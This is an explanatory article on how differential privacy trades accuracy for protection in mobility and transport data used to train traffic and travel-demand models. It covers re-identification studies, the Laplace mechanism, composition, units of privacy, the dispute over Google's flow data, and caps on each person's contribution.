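# The accuracy cost of differential privacy in mobility and transport data used to train AI models

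## What do travel records reveal, and what does differential privacy promise?

Mobility data record how people and vehicles move, and come from phones, vehicles, tickets or sensors. Transport agencies, map companies and researchers use them to train models that forecast traffic, estimate travel demand, simulate road networks and time traffic lights. The same records can show where a person lives, works and sleeps. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one protected unit, such as one trip or one person's data, changes the probability of any output by only a bounded amount. Data holders usually provide it by adding random noise to what they publish. The noise makes the published figures less accurate, and the errors carry over to models trained on them. A stronger guarantee needs more noise, so data holders who use differential privacy must decide how much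 accuracy to give up.

### The data and what agencies train on them

Phones supply the most detailed records. An app with permission to use location can report GPS positions accurate to a few metres, many times a day. Phone operators keep a coarser log, storing the time of each call a customer makes and the antenna that carried it. Connected vehicles send positions and speeds, and some also report events such as hard braking. Smart-card systems record when and where a passenger boards or passes a gate. Roadside counters, such as wire loops under the road surface, record that a vehicle passed but normally not whose it was.

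Every source on that list except the roadside counter can yield a trajectory, which is a time-ordered list of locations for one trip or one person. A planner with a counter on a bridge knows that 900 vehicles crossed between eight and nine. The planner needs trajectories to find out where those vehicles came from and where they went, but trajectories are also the records that expose people.

The models fall into a few groups. Short-term forecasting models estimate speeds and travel times over the next minutes or hours. Google Maps, for example, combines information from users' smartphones with historical data (Oliveto, 2026, *How Does Google Maps Predict Traffic?*), some of which come from governments (Wang, 2026, *How Google Maps uses AI to forecast traffic*). Longer-term planning starts from an origin-destination matrix, a table of how many trips go from each zone to each other zone in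 a given period. Simulations use such a matrix to send virtual vehicles through a copy of the road network, so that engineers can test a lane closure before carrying it out. Signal-timing models set the length of green phases from measured traffic volumes and delays.

Google Research works on all of these in its Mobility AI programme. *Introducing Mobility AI* (Arora and Kuznetsov, 2025) describes how the team adjusts origin-destination matrices to reproduce observed traffic, and how it models the way a road slows as vehicle volume rises, using data from only some of the vehicles on it. Engineers used to calibrate simulations with readings from sparse roadside sensors, which confined most simulations to a single highway or arterial road. The Google team calibrates with speeds, counts and travel times along whole paths, and aims to cover metropolitan networks with thousands of road segments.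 The programme also includes signal timing, through the Green Light project, and evaluations of policies such as New York's congestion pricing.

Arora and Kuznetsov call the speeds, counts and travel times behind the simulations "aggregated and anonymized", but they don't give an epsilon (ε), the number that measures the strength of a differential privacy guarantee. Google may well apply such a guarantee, but nobody can work out from their announcement how much the figures could disclose about one traveller. *How mobility gives language models a deeper understanding of place* (Siampou and Choudhury, 2026), which describes a newer use of mobility data, also uses both words without giving an ε. Siampou and Choudhury took arrival times, lengths of stay and surrounding movement patterns from public benchmark datasets and added them to a language model's representations of shops and other places.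 This improved estimates of busyness at unfamiliar places by up to 24.7%, so demand for such data is spreading beyond transport.

### Why removing names is not enough

Trajectories can reveal a great deal about people even without their names. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye, 2021) lists what earlier researchers had predicted from location data alone: home and workplace, income, hours of sleep, gender and age, personality, and who a person's friends are. Anyone who knows a few places and times where a person was can also search the file for trajectories that fit. If only one fits, the searcher has found that person's trajectory and can see every other place it records.

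*Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013) examined fifteen months of phone data for 1.5 million people. The data gave each person's location hour by hour, with precision limited by the spacing of the operator's antennas. Four points, each a place and an hour, were enough to single out 95% of the people.

Four points are little information about a person, and Farzanehfar and colleagues mention that someone could get them from geotagged posts, online check-ins or simply seeing the person make a call. De Montjoye and colleagues found that making the data coarser reduces uniqueness only slowly, as about the one-tenth power of the resolution. Taken at face value, this means that data ten times coarser keep roughly four fifths of their uniqueness but give a traffic engineer only a tenth of the detail.

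The 95% figure varies by dataset. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* reports that four points identify nearly 75% of people in phone records from the Chinese city of Shenzhen, and that further points raise the share only to about 80%. People who use their phones less leave fewer traces to match.

A more serious objection is that 1.5 million people is only the population of a small country, and in a larger population more people should share their known points with someone else. On these grounds, the privacy researcher Khaled El Emam estimated that four points would single out only about 1% of people in a dataset of some 20 million. Farzanehfar and colleagues tested the objection on three months of records for a million people by measuring uniqueness in samples of increasing size. With three known points, the share of people who were unique fell from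 98% among 100,000 people to 93% among a million. With four points, it was still 98% among a million. They then applied El Emam's method to a sample of 200,000 people to predict uniqueness in the full million with two points. The method predicted 30%, but the true figure was about 70%, because the method assumes that every person in the data is either unique or matches exactly one other person.

Extrapolating their model to 60 million people, roughly the population of Italy, they estimate that four points would single out 93% of them. They also proved a much weaker lower bound of 22% with four points and 87% with five, assuming that people's trajectories are independent draws from one common distribution. Even 22% is far above the 5% re-identification risk that the United Nations' Centre for Humanitarian Data accepts. The exact share in a national dataset remains uncertain, but it is very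 unlikely to be small.

Data holders still release trajectories after this kind of treatment. A careful example is *YJMob100K*, a public dataset for human mobility research that covers 100,000 phone users in an undisclosed Japanese metropolitan area over 75 days. Its makers replaced exact positions with grid cells of 500 by 500 metres, rounded times to half hours and masked the calendar dates. Those cells and time slots are finer than the square kilometre and the hour at which Farzanehfar and colleagues measured 98%. Most of the protection must therefore come from hiding the city and the dates, and an outsider who worked out both could start matching records.

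### Why adding people up is not enough either

The Google posts also used the word "aggregated". A table of totals contains no trajectories to match, and for decades statistical offices have made such tables safer with small-count suppression, which deletes every cell whose count falls below a threshold. *A Zero Auxiliary Knowledge Membership Inference Attack on Aggregate Location Data* (2024) explains that this method assumes rare values are the dangerous ones. If only two people travelled from a village to a clinic on Tuesday morning, for example, the neighbours can guess who they were.

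Suppressing small counts can still reveal whether a particular person made a trip when the true count is close to the threshold. Suppose counts below ten are left blank, and someone already knows the nine other people who made the trip to a clinic. They can find out whether a tenth person also went by checking whether the cell shows a ten or is blank.

Large counts can also reveal information about individuals. In *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, Dwork and Roth (2014) describe a differencing attack, in which someone subtracts one total from another when each is harmless on its own. Suppose a transit agency publishes that 8,214 cardholders entered a station on Monday morning. One customer then withdraws consent, and the agency deletes that customer's records and publishes a corrected figure of 8,213. Both counts are far above any threshold, but anyone who knows whose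 records were deleted can compare them and learn that the customer was at the station. An auditor could try to catch such pairs before publication, but Dwork and Roth point out that refusing to answer can itself reveal information, and that for rich enough questions no procedure can find every dangerous pair. Researchers have also inferred facts about individuals from real location totals, for instance in *What Does The Crowd Say About You?* (2017).

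### The definition

Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith proposed differential privacy in 2006 as a property of the publishing procedure. Whether the output looks anonymous plays no part in it. One of the first large public uses was a travel product, the US Census Bureau's commuting map OnTheMap. The formal statement, as Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, give it in the journal version of their paper, concerns a randomised procedure M and two datasets D and D′ that differ by one protected unit. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

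Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

The probability of any result the procedure might publish is at most e^ε times as high with your trip in the data as without it. The same bound holds with D and D′ swapped, so including your trip cannot lower the probability by more than that factor either. At ε = 0 the two probabilities are equal, and the output carries no information about the data. At ε = 0.1 they can differ by a factor of up to about 1.1, at ε = 1 by about 2.7, and at ε = 10 by about 22,000.

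The data holder chooses the unit of data to protect, which can be one visit, one person's day or everything about a person. An ε means little unless the holder specifies this unit. The examples below protect single trips.

A fixed rule, which always gives the same output for the same data, cannot satisfy differential privacy unless it ignores the data altogether. Otherwise, some single change in the data would turn one certain result into another. Small-count suppression is a fixed rule, so on its own it has no ε. The differential privacy guarantee also holds regardless of what an outsider already knows, whether that is four points on a person's trajectory or the complete records of everybody else.

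Differential privacy limits the effect of including a person's records in the data, but it does not prevent general conclusions that apply to that person. Dwork and Roth give the example of a medical study showing that smoking causes cancer. An insurer may then raise a smoker's premium, but it would have done so whether or not that smoker was in the study. Likewise, if noisy counts show that nearly everyone on a housing estate commutes to the port, an outsider can guess where any resident works, even one who has never owned a phone. Differential privacy does not prevent that guess, and data that did would be useless for planning a bus line.

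Many systems use a looser version that lets the probability exceed the ε bound by a small amount, delta (δ). The right-hand side of the formula becomes e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ. The more people the data covers, the smaller δ has to be. With a million people and δ equal to one in a million, a procedure could publish each person's complete trajectory with a probability of one in a million and still meet the definition, which would expose one person per release on average. Dwork and colleagues therefore want δ much smaller than one divided by the number of records.

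### One count, three values of ε

The standard way to meet the definition for a number is the Laplace mechanism. It has two ingredients. The first is sensitivity, the most that one protected unit can change the result. The second is random noise from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. Its width depends on one number, the scale, and the rule is

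noise scale = sensitivity / ε.

One cell of an origin-destination matrix might count 120 trips from a suburb to the city centre between eight and nine. Adding or removing one trip changes the count by one, so the sensitivity is 1 and the noise scale is 1/ε.

| ε | Noise scale (also the average size of the error) | 95% of errors are smaller than | Average error on a count of 120 | Average error on a count of 4 |
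|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 30 | 8.3% | 250% |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.8% | 25% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.08% | 2.5% |

To see why this hides a trip, suppose that ε is 1 and the agency publishes 123. The noise was 3 if the true count was 120, and 2 if it was 121. The Laplace curve falls by a factor of e, about 2.7, for each scale length away from zero. The scale here is 1, so the agency is about 2.7 times as likely to publish 123 if the true count is 121 as it is if the true count is 120. This ratio is e^ε, and no published figure could be more than e^ε times as likely under one of these counts as under the other. With ε = 0.1 the curve is ten times wider, and one trip changes the likelihood by only about 10%.

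The bottom row of the table, ε = 10, has almost no error but also offers little privacy. The noise is smaller than one half more than 99% of the time, so rounding a single published figure to the nearest whole number nearly always recovers the exact count.

The last column shows which counts lose the most accuracy. The noise is the same size whatever the count, so it barely affects the figure for a busy corridor but can make the figure for a quiet pair of zones unusable. At ε = 0.1, the published number for a cell with four trips may easily be −9 or 17. Accuracy therefore depends on how finely the data holder divides the data as well as on ε.

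Publishing a whole table of trip counts can use no more ε than publishing a single cell. Each trip has one origin, one destination and one starting hour, so it falls into exactly one cell, and adding or removing it changes one count by one. Dwork and colleagues showed that a data holder can therefore add noise of scale 1/ε to every cell and use only ε in total. Earlier methods needed noise in proportion to the number of cells, which is 250,000 for a city with 500 zones.

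The same mechanism is commonly used in two arrangements. In central differential privacy, a trusted holder collects the true data and adds noise to what it releases. In local differential privacy, each phone or vehicle adds noise before it sends anything, so nobody else holds the true data.

### Repeated releases and later processing

Transport agencies usually publish several tables, such as trips by origin and destination, vehicles by road, and travellers by mode, and a single journey affects all of them. Under a rule of differential privacy called composition, the privacy losses from these tables add up. Three tables from the same trips, each at ε = 1, together satisfy a guarantee of ε = 3. The rule still holds if an analyst looks at the first table before deciding what to ask for next.

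A data holder can therefore set a privacy budget, the total ε it allows across all releases from the same data, and stop releasing data when it reaches that total. With a budget of 1 and ten tables of equal importance, each table gets ε = 0.1 and ten times the noise that a single table would have needed. This is one of the main reasons differential privacy reduces accuracy more in practice than the example of a single count suggests. The problem is greatest for live traffic services, which release new figures every few minutes. If the guarantee is to cover a person rather than a trip, ε also adds up from day to day, because each day's figures include the same people.

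Composition also works across organisations that don't coordinate. Dwork and colleagues give the example of two hospitals that each run an ε-private analysis. For a patient of both, the joint output is 2ε-private. The same arithmetic applies to a phone operator and a navigation company with customers in common. There is no comparable rule for removing names, because two files that are each hard to link to a person may become easy to link once someone combines them.

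A second rule, post-processing, helps the data holder. Anything computed from a differentially private output, without going back to the original data, keeps the same guarantee, even if someone later uses new datasets or faster computers. This holds because the output is about equally likely with or without a given trip, so anything derived from it is too. An agency can therefore replace negative counts with zero, round to whole numbers, or make the cells of a matrix consistent with one another without changing ε.

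For machine learning, this is the most useful property of differential privacy. A traffic forecaster trained on counts that already carry the noise has the same guarantee as the counts, so an engineer can retrain it on those counts, tune it and sell it without using more of the privacy budget. The alternative is to train on the true data with DP-SGD, a method that limits each example's influence and adds noise at every training step. Post-processing does not necessarily restore the accuracy lost to noise. Replacing a noisy count of −9 with 0 gives a more sensible number, but it doesn't show whether the true count was 0 or 4.

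### What ε means for an attacker

The factor e^ε is hard to picture, and a translation into an attacker's certainty helps. Imagine someone who knows every record in a dataset except one and wants to find out whether a particular person's trip is in it. Before seeing the published figures, the attacker holds some odds that it is. By Bayes' rule, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by how much likelier the published output is with the trip than without it. Differential privacy limits that multiplier to e^ε. An attacker who starts at even odds can thus end with a certainty of at most

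e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

An attacker who starts with a 50% chance of being right can reach at most 52.5% when ε = 0.1 and 73% when ε = 1. When ε = 10 the limit is 99.995%, so the formula no longer guarantees meaningful protection. Privacy budgets add up, so releasing three tables at ε = 1 each raises the limit from 73% to 95%.

*Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail*, a post by Ted on a privacy researcher's blog, explains an old survey technique that reaches this ceiling exactly. A researcher asks people whether they have taken illegal drugs. Each person tosses a coin and tells the truth on heads. On tails, they toss again and answer yes or no according to the second toss. A drug user then answers yes with a probability of 75% and a non-user with a probability of 25%. The ratio of these probabilities is three, which corresponds to an ε of about 1.1. Someone who initially thought a respondent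 was equally likely to be a user or a non-user should put the probability of drug use at 75% after a yes and 25% after a no. With a thousand answers, the researcher can still estimate the share of drug users quite well, because the number of random answers is predictable.

The attacker's initial suspicion matters as much as ε. In Ted's example, an attacker with a 10% suspicion can reach 94% at ε = 5. One with no particular reason for suspicion, who starts at one in a thousand, can reach at most 0.3% at ε = 1, about 13% at ε = 5 and 96% at ε = 10. These upper limits assume that the attacker already has everyone else's records and sees the most revealing output the procedure could produce. At a large ε, the mathematical guarantee no longer rules out identifying a traveller, but this does not prove that anyone can do it, because real attackers know less and usually see less revealing outputs.

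## Is one trip protected, or everything about a person?

In the examples so far, ε applied to a single trip. Most people make several trips a day and repeat many of them, so data that hide each trip well may still reveal the person who made them. Two data holders can therefore both promise ε = 1 but give their travellers very different protection if they choose different units of privacy.

### From one location report to a whole person

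*SoK* (Buchholz, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2024) describes the units of protection that researchers use for trajectories. The smallest is one location report. Protecting it hides whether a phone was at a certain spot at a certain moment, but treats each report separately, even though reports from the same trip are closely related. A car that was on a motorway at 8:00 and at 8:02 was almost certainly on it at 8:01, and attackers have used such links to reconstruct routes. Buchholz and colleagues therefore advise against this unit for trajectories.

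A larger unit is everything a person does within a sliding window of time. Kellaris, Papadopoulos and colleagues proposed it in *Differentially Private Event Sequences over Infinite Streams* for services that publish continuously, such as live counts of vehicles by area. They call it w-event privacy, where w is the number of consecutive releases in the window. The ε values for the releases in any window cannot add up to more than the promised total. If a service updates every five minutes and sets w to 12, each window lasts an hour. Splitting ε equally gives each update a twelfth of the total, which means twelve times the noise it would have with the full ε. As old updates drop out of the window, their share becomes available again, so the service can run indefinitely.

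Protecting a person's entire history in an endless stream would require unlimited noise, because the person can keep appearing in new releases. This is why the University of Salzburg's *Benchmarking w-event differential privacy mechanisms* calls w-event privacy the "current gold standard" for data streams. Kellaris and colleagues also designed a system that privately checks whether the counts have changed much since the last release. If they haven't, it repeats the old figures and saves most of the ε for later. A more recent variant, in *Infinite Stream Estimation under Personalized w-Event Privacy* by Du, Cheng and colleagues, lets each person have a different privacy requirement. The remaining weakness is in protecting repeated trips. A one-hour window covers one drive to a clinic, but eight weekly drives fall into eight separate windows, and their privacy losses add up.

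The next unit is a whole trip. It is common in machine learning because DP-SGD protects individual training examples, and an example is often one trajectory. The larger units are the person-day, which covers everything someone does in a day, and the person, which covers all of someone's records in the dataset.

Composition can convert a privacy guarantee from one unit to another. Suppose a phone sends 20 location reports on every trip, and its owner makes four trips a day, each under an hour, for 30 days. A guarantee of ε = 1 for each unit can then add up over the month as follows.

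| Unit of privacy | What ε = 1 covers | Total ε for the person's month |
|---|---|---|
| Location report | One position at one time | 2,400 |
| One-hour sliding window | All positions within any hour | 120 |
| Trip | One trajectory | 120 |
| Person-day | All trips in one day | 30 |
| Person | All 120 trips | 1 |

These totals are upper limits. With simple Laplace noise on trip counts, protecting this person's whole month at ε = 1 takes 120 times as much noise as protecting each trip at ε = 1.

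Buchholz and colleagues regard protecting individual trips as a promising compromise for training neural networks, but warn that homes and workplaces recur in many trips by the same person. Authors do not always make clear whether they protect a trip or a person. The review *Generative Models for Synthetic Urban Mobility Data* (2024) found that nearly all the differentially private trip generators it covered protect a person only if that person contributed a single trajectory. It names only two publications that properly handle people who contributed more than one.

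### The dispute over Google's flow data

The best-known argument about the unit of privacy concerns one of the largest mobility datasets used in research. *Hierarchical organization of urban mobility and its connection with city livability* (Bassolas, Barbosa-Filho and colleagues, 2019) compared movement in cities around the world using trips by 300 million people who had switched on Google's Location History. For each week of 2016 and each pair of map cells, the dataset gives the number of people who went from one cell to the other at least once. Each cell covers about 1.27 square kilometres. Google added Laplace noise of scale 1/0.66, or about 1.5, to each count and then deleted every pair whose noisy count was below 100.

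The paper reported a guarantee of ε = 0.66 and δ = 2.1 × 10^−29, and called it "very strong". The δ is the chance that noise lifts a pair with a single traveller up to the threshold of 100, which equals ½ × e^(−0.66 × 99). The paper also stated that an attacker trying to tell whether a user was included could improve on a random guess by at most about 16%. This is a gain of 16 percentage points, because e^0.66 is 1.93 and an attacker who starts at 50% certainty can reach at most 1.93/2.93, or 66%.

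*On the difficulty of achieving Differential Privacy in practice* (Houssiau, Rocher and de Montjoye, 2022) objected that this limit holds only if nobody contributes more than one trip. That was implausible in Atlanta, where the dataset had 46,333 pairs of cells with at least 100 people each. With one trip per person, this would require about 4.6 million contributors in an area of 5 million people, but only about two thirds of American mobile phone users navigate mainly with Google Maps. The original researchers later confirmed that each person contributes every distinct trip they make in a week, with repeats counted once.

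Houssiau and colleagues calculated the privacy loss for a whole person, assuming up to ten distinct trips a day, or 70 a week. Each trip changes a different count by one, so the loss is 70 × 0.66 = 46.2 over a week and 52 × 46.2 = 2,402.4 over a year. The calculation was deliberately cautious, and few people travel that much. But even 32 distinct trips a week give a loss of 21.1 over a week and about 1,098 over a year. Under the formula, an attacker could be practically certain at any of these values.

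Because a large ε does not prove that an attack would succeed, they also ran one. They took call records from a phone network, built a weekly table of trips as Google had described, and added the same noise. Their attacker knew everyone's records, including the target's, and tried to determine whether the table included the target's. The attacker subtracted everyone else's trips from the published counts. In each cell that the target's trips would have affected, this left noise around one if the target was included and noise around zero if not. Each cell gives only weak evidence, but the evidence adds up over many cells. Over 10,000 trials for each number of trips, the attacker was right 70.5% of the time about someone with three distinct trips, already above the 66% limit. One of the three researchers had made 39 trips in a typical week, 32 of them distinct, according to his Google timeline.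 For someone with 32 distinct trips, the attacker was right 95.4% of the time.

The test's use of another company's data matters little, because once the attacker has subtracted everyone else's trips, the success rate depends on the noise and on the number of cells the target affects. A simple normal approximation, which needs no phone data, gives a success rate of about 70% for three trips and 96% for 32. It assumes that all the target's trips fall into published cells. Google deleted pairs of places with few trips between them, so a person who made many unusual trips would give the attacker fewer cells to use.

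Bassolas, Barbosa-Filho and colleagues (2022) replied to Houssiau and colleagues that the guarantee applied to each origin-destination pair in each week, so it protected the fact that someone went from A to B during week W but had never covered a person's entire contribution. They agreed that the 16-point figure does not hold for the whole dataset and conceded that "we should have been more specific to avoid confusion". They added that, because their cells are coarse, 39 recorded trips would probably produce fewer contributions than Houssiau and colleagues assumed. They called an attacker with perfect knowledge of the dataset "unrealistic in practice" and stood by their description of the data as anonymous for all practical purposes.

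Houssiau and colleagues were right about the original claim. The 2019 paper referred to an attacker who wants to know "whether a user was included", and for that question the 16-point limit fails for almost anyone who travels regularly. Even if coarser cells reduced the 32 trips to ten, the same approximation would still give the attacker about 83%. The narrower guarantee also weakens with repetition, because a commuter who makes the same trip every week adds one to the same pair in all 52 weekly tables. The losses add up to 34.3 for the question of whether that person makes that trip.

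Bassolas and colleagues established that the guarantee is sound for one pair in one week. Their point about the attacker is fair, and Houssiau and colleagues wrote that such an attacker was probably unrealistic when the recipients are trusted researchers. Nobody in the exchange extracted a real person's trips from Google's data. The dispute shows that the formal guarantee did not protect a person, but it does not settle how much a realistic attacker could have learned. Readers of Google's public announcement could not have noticed the problem. In *New Insights into Human Mobility with Privacy Preserving Aggregation*, Sadilek and Dotiwalla (2019) wrote that the method ensured that "no individual user's journey can be identified", but gave neither an ε nor a unit of privacy.

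### Capping what each person adds

To protect people rather than single trips, a data holder needs to know the most that one person can change the result. *Differential Privacy*, part of the documentation for the open-source reporting tool dp-mobility-report, gives the example of someone who made ten trips. Removing this person lowers the counts in an origin-destination matrix by ten in total, whether the trips were all between the same two zones or between ten different pairs. The sensitivity is therefore ten, and every cell needs ten times as much noise as it would for trip-level protection. Someone else might make 50 trips or 500, so without a cap on trips per person, the sensitivity has no limit. Using the highest number found in the data is unsafe, because that number reveals something about the most active traveller.

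Data holders therefore cap how many trips one person may add, a limit called a contribution bound. If someone exceeds it, the holder keeps a random selection of their trips and discards the rest. The amount of noise then depends on the cap. The disadvantage is that the discarded trips all come from frequent travellers.

If 900 people make two trips each in a week and 100 people make 20 each, the total is 3,800 trips. Capping each person at 20 trips keeps all of them but, at ε = 1, requires noise of scale 20 in each cell. Capping each person at two reduces the scale to two, but it discards 1,800 trips and cuts the frequent travellers' share from 53% to 10%. Multiplying every count by 1.9 would restore the total but not that share. If the frequent travellers are delivery drivers, a demand model trained on the capped data will underestimate traffic around depots. More data of the same kind will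 make the noise smaller relative to the counts but will not correct this underestimate.

### Measurements on three datasets

Kapp and colleagues measured both effects in *Towards Standardized Mobility Reports with User-Level Privacy* (2022). They designed a standard report on travel data, with visits to each zone, flows between zones and similar statistics, and compared noisy versions with the originals for three datasets. GeoLife contains 18,670 GPS-recorded trips by 182 volunteers, mostly in Beijing, over several years. The Madrid dataset is a survey of 75,208 residents of the region about their trips on one weekday. The Berlin dataset contains about 1.4 million simulated trips by 378,759 artificial residents on a typical working day. The Madrid and Berlin data cover a single day per person, so protecting a person in them means protecting a person-day.

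The table shows their results at ε = 1, with the cap set to the largest number of trips anyone made, so no trips were lost. The visit error is the average distance each visit would have to move to turn the original map into the noisy one. The flow error compares origin-destination matrices on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Dataset | Most trips by one person | Visit error, trip protected | Visit error, person protected | Flow error, trip protected | Flow error, person protected |
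|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoLife | 2,153 | 354 m | 17,142 m | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| Madrid | 20 | 19 m | 202 m | 1.78 | 1.96 |
| Berlin | 16 | 1.2 m | 10 m | 0.60 | 1.44 |

Protecting everything about a person instead of one trip multiplied the visit error by about 8 in Berlin, 11 in Madrid and 48 in GeoLife. For most purposes, a shift of 10 or even 200 metres is harmless when the zones are kilometres wide, but the GeoLife map became useless. One volunteer made more than a tenth of all the trips, and each trip counts as two visits, so hiding that person takes noise of scale 4,306 in zones that average fewer than 40 visits. Some statistics lose no extra accuracy when the whole person is protected. For example, the typical distance that people range from the centre of their movements has one value per person, so its sensitivity is 1 however often they travel.

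The flow errors overstate the problem for many uses, because the measure counts any positive noisy value in an empty cell as a complete error. The Madrid matrix has 1.6 million cells for only 223,000 trips, so at least 86% of its cells are empty. A planner interested only in the busiest corridors would see smaller errors. But person-level noise clearly damaged the matrix as a whole even in Berlin, where the average cell holds more than nine trips.

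Kapp and colleagues then varied the cap on trips per person. Before any noise was added, keeping one random trip per person shifted visits by only about 200 metres in Madrid and 60 metres in Berlin, because people mostly return to a few places. It affected total trip counts much more, removing 66% of trips in Madrid, 73% in Berlin and 99% in GeoLife. A data holder can avoid part of this problem by using a high cap for totals and a low one for maps, which Kapp and colleagues recommend for future versions of the report.

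The best cap depended on ε as well as on the statistic. For visits in Madrid at ε = 1, the error began to rise once the cap exceeded five trips. In Berlin, this happened at six trips, and only at the much stronger privacy setting of ε = 0.1. For GeoLife's total trip count at ε = 0.1, raising the cap from 215 trips to 2,153 increased the error from 32% to 103%. In most cases, the largest improvement came from a cap at the 90th percentile, the number of trips that nine in ten people do not exceed. The cap mattered less at large values of ε because there was little noise to reduce.

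Origin-destination matrices remained inaccurate even when each person's trips were capped. A cap of four trips caused an error of only 17% in Madrid and 19% in Berlin before noise, but with noise the Berlin error stayed above 100% until ε reached 10. Kapp and colleagues question whether person-level protection of such matrices is feasible at all with data of this size. A phone operator with millions of customers would have a smaller relative error, because the counts would be larger while the noise stayed the same.

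Their results are optimistic because each statistic received the full ε, which a real report would have to divide among all its statistics, and because the caps came from the data without privacy protection for that step. Caps are also difficult to use in practice because a data holder can enforce them only by keeping an identifier that links each person's trips, and privacy guidance usually recommends deleting such identifiers.

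### Bus speeds in an Indian city

Averages raise the same problem as counts. In *Mean Estimation with User-Level Privacy for Spatio-Temporal IoT Datasets*, Rameshwar, Tandon and colleagues (2024) studied how to publish the average speed of buses in one hexagon of a city map during one hour of the day. The protected "user" is a bus, identified by its licence plate, and the guarantee does not cover passengers. They wanted to keep each bus's speeds private because speeds reflect the driver's behaviour and could affect insurance premiums.

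Over three days, 217 buses supplied 17,166 speed readings with an average of 20.67 km/h. The median bus supplied 46 readings and the busiest 417. No speed exceeds 65 km/h, so replacing all the readings of one bus can change the average by at most

65 × 417 / 17,166 = 1.58 km/h.

At ε = 1, protecting all of a bus's readings with Laplace noise adds an average error of about 1.6 km/h, or about 8% of the true speed. Protecting a single reading would add an average error of only 65/17,166, or 0.004 km/h. The noise is 417 times as large because it has to cover every reading from the busiest bus, which supplied just 2.4% of the data.

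Rameshwar and colleagues reduced the noise by capping the number of readings from each bus, packing the readings into groups of equal capacity with each bus in only one group, and averaging the group averages. With 164 groups, one bus can move the result by at most 65/164, or 0.40 km/h, a quarter of the original figure. Some of their methods also narrowed the range of speeds. For ε between 0.5 and 2, all the capping methods were much more accurate than adding noise alone, with little difference between them.

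In simulated data, increasing the number of buses tenfold cut the sensitivity of the plain average to a tenth. Collecting ten times as many readings from the same buses did not reduce it, because the busiest bus's contribution grew along with the total. A company that tracks the same vehicles more often therefore won't lower the sensitivity unless it also changes its method.

In a talk on this research, Rameshwar (2024), in *Differentially Private Release of Spatio-Temporal Data Statistics*, presented the trade-off as a formula for the largest error that any set of speeds could produce:

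worst error = U × (share of readings discarded) + U × cap / (ε × readings kept),

where U is the top speed. Lowering the cap increases the first term and generally reduces the second. The best cap never falls as ε rises, because there is less noise to offset the loss of data.

An alternative to discarding readings is to keep them all and limit those of the heaviest contributors to a narrower range. *Bounding User Contributions for User-Level Differentially Private Mean Estimation* (Rameshwar and Tandon, 2025) proves that this gives the smallest worst-case error within a broad class of methods. The second-largest contributor sets the threshold for limiting readings at ε = 1, and the twentieth-largest sets it at ε = 0.1. If the threshold bus had 200 readings, the method would move any speed from a bus with 417 readings into the range from 17 to 48 km/h. Because the method guards against every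 possible dataset, it ignores that these buses average about 21 km/h, and it would raise many of their slower readings.

A bus also crosses several hexagons, and its privacy losses add up. *On Improving the Composition Privacy Loss in Differential Privacy* (Rameshwar and Tandon, 2024) studies how to publish speed statistics for many hexagons at once. Simple composition multiplies the ε for one hexagon by the number of hexagons. But a bus loses privacy only in the hexagons it visits, and no bus in the Indian data visited more than 11, so the total loss is at most 11 times the ε for one hexagon. The paper lowers this limit further by removing selected buses from selected hexagons without raising the worst error in any hexagon. Users must already accept the error in the least accurate hexagon, so the others can lose some data as long as their errors stay below that level. The gains were clearest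 at small values of ε.

All these bus results assume that anyone may know how many readings each vehicle supplied in each place. That is reasonable for buses on published routes, but for private cars the counts would reveal where each car had been. The same method would therefore hide how fast someone drove to a clinic, but not that they went there.

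## Why does finer detail in place and time cost more accuracy?

If each person's trips are capped, dividing a table into smaller zones or shorter periods makes the counts smaller but leaves the noise in each cell unchanged. The noise therefore distorts each count more, and places with the fewest trips lose the most accuracy.

### The same noise on smaller counts

Suppose a transport agency counts at most 10 trips a day from each person and sets ε = 1 for everything a person does in a day. Removing one person changes the day's table of trips between zones by up to 10 trips, so every cell gets Laplace noise of scale 10, and the average error is 10 trips. That is an error of 0.2% for a pair of zones with 5,000 daily trips, but 50% for a pair with 20.

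If the agency now publishes the busy pair by quarter-hour, the 5,000 trips fall into 96 cells of about 52 trips each. One person can still change the table by at most 10 trips, so the noise scale stays at 10, and the average error in a cell rises to about 19%. In the middle of the night, when a cell may hold two trips, the noise is usually larger than the count.

Adding the 96 noisy cells back together gives a daily total with roughly ten times the error of a direct count. Positive and negative errors partly cancel, so the error grows only with the square root of the number of cells. The total is off by about 110 trips on average, or 2.2%. The agency could publish a separate daily total, but it would then have to split the day's ε between the two tables.

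Finer detail in space multiplies the cells faster than finer detail in time, because each trip has an origin and a destination. Halving the width of square zones produces four times as many zones and 16 times as many origin-destination pairs. A 125-metre grid has 4,096 times as many pairs as a one-kilometre grid of the same city.

### Bias from deleting small and negative counts

Laplace noise is equally likely to raise or lower a count, so its errors average out to zero. After two common ways of tidying a table, they no longer do.

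Suppressing small counts makes totals too low. *Reliability-Aware Refinement of High-Resolution Human Mobility Origin-Destination Tables* (Shida, Susuta and colleagues, 2026) examines hourly trip tables for Tokyo on a 125-metre grid. The phone operator KDDI builds the tables from subscribers' GPS traces, scales them up to match the population and masks every cell with fewer than 10 trips over 21 weekdays. A zero in the table may therefore mean that nobody travelled or that a few people did. Analysts cannot treat the masked cells as random gaps, because a cell's own count determines whether KDDI masks it. If a thousand origin-destination pairs have four trips each, suppression removes all 4,000 trips from the total.

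Shida and colleagues fill in some of the missing trips by combining the released counts with a model that predicts flows from the homes and businesses around each origin. Where the two disagree strongly, the released count gets more weight. They tested the method by randomly thinning the released table and trying to recover it. Their estimates were closer to the released table than the thinned table was. They could not check whether the method recovers the masked trips, because the true counts are not available.

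KDDI's masking is a fixed rule and has no ε, but a version of suppression does satisfy differential privacy. Boninsegna and Silvestri (2024), in *Differentially Private Release of Hierarchical Origin/Destination Data with a TopDown Approach*, describe how it adds Laplace noise to every non-empty cell and then sets to zero any result below

threshold = 1 + 2 × ln(2/δ) / ε.

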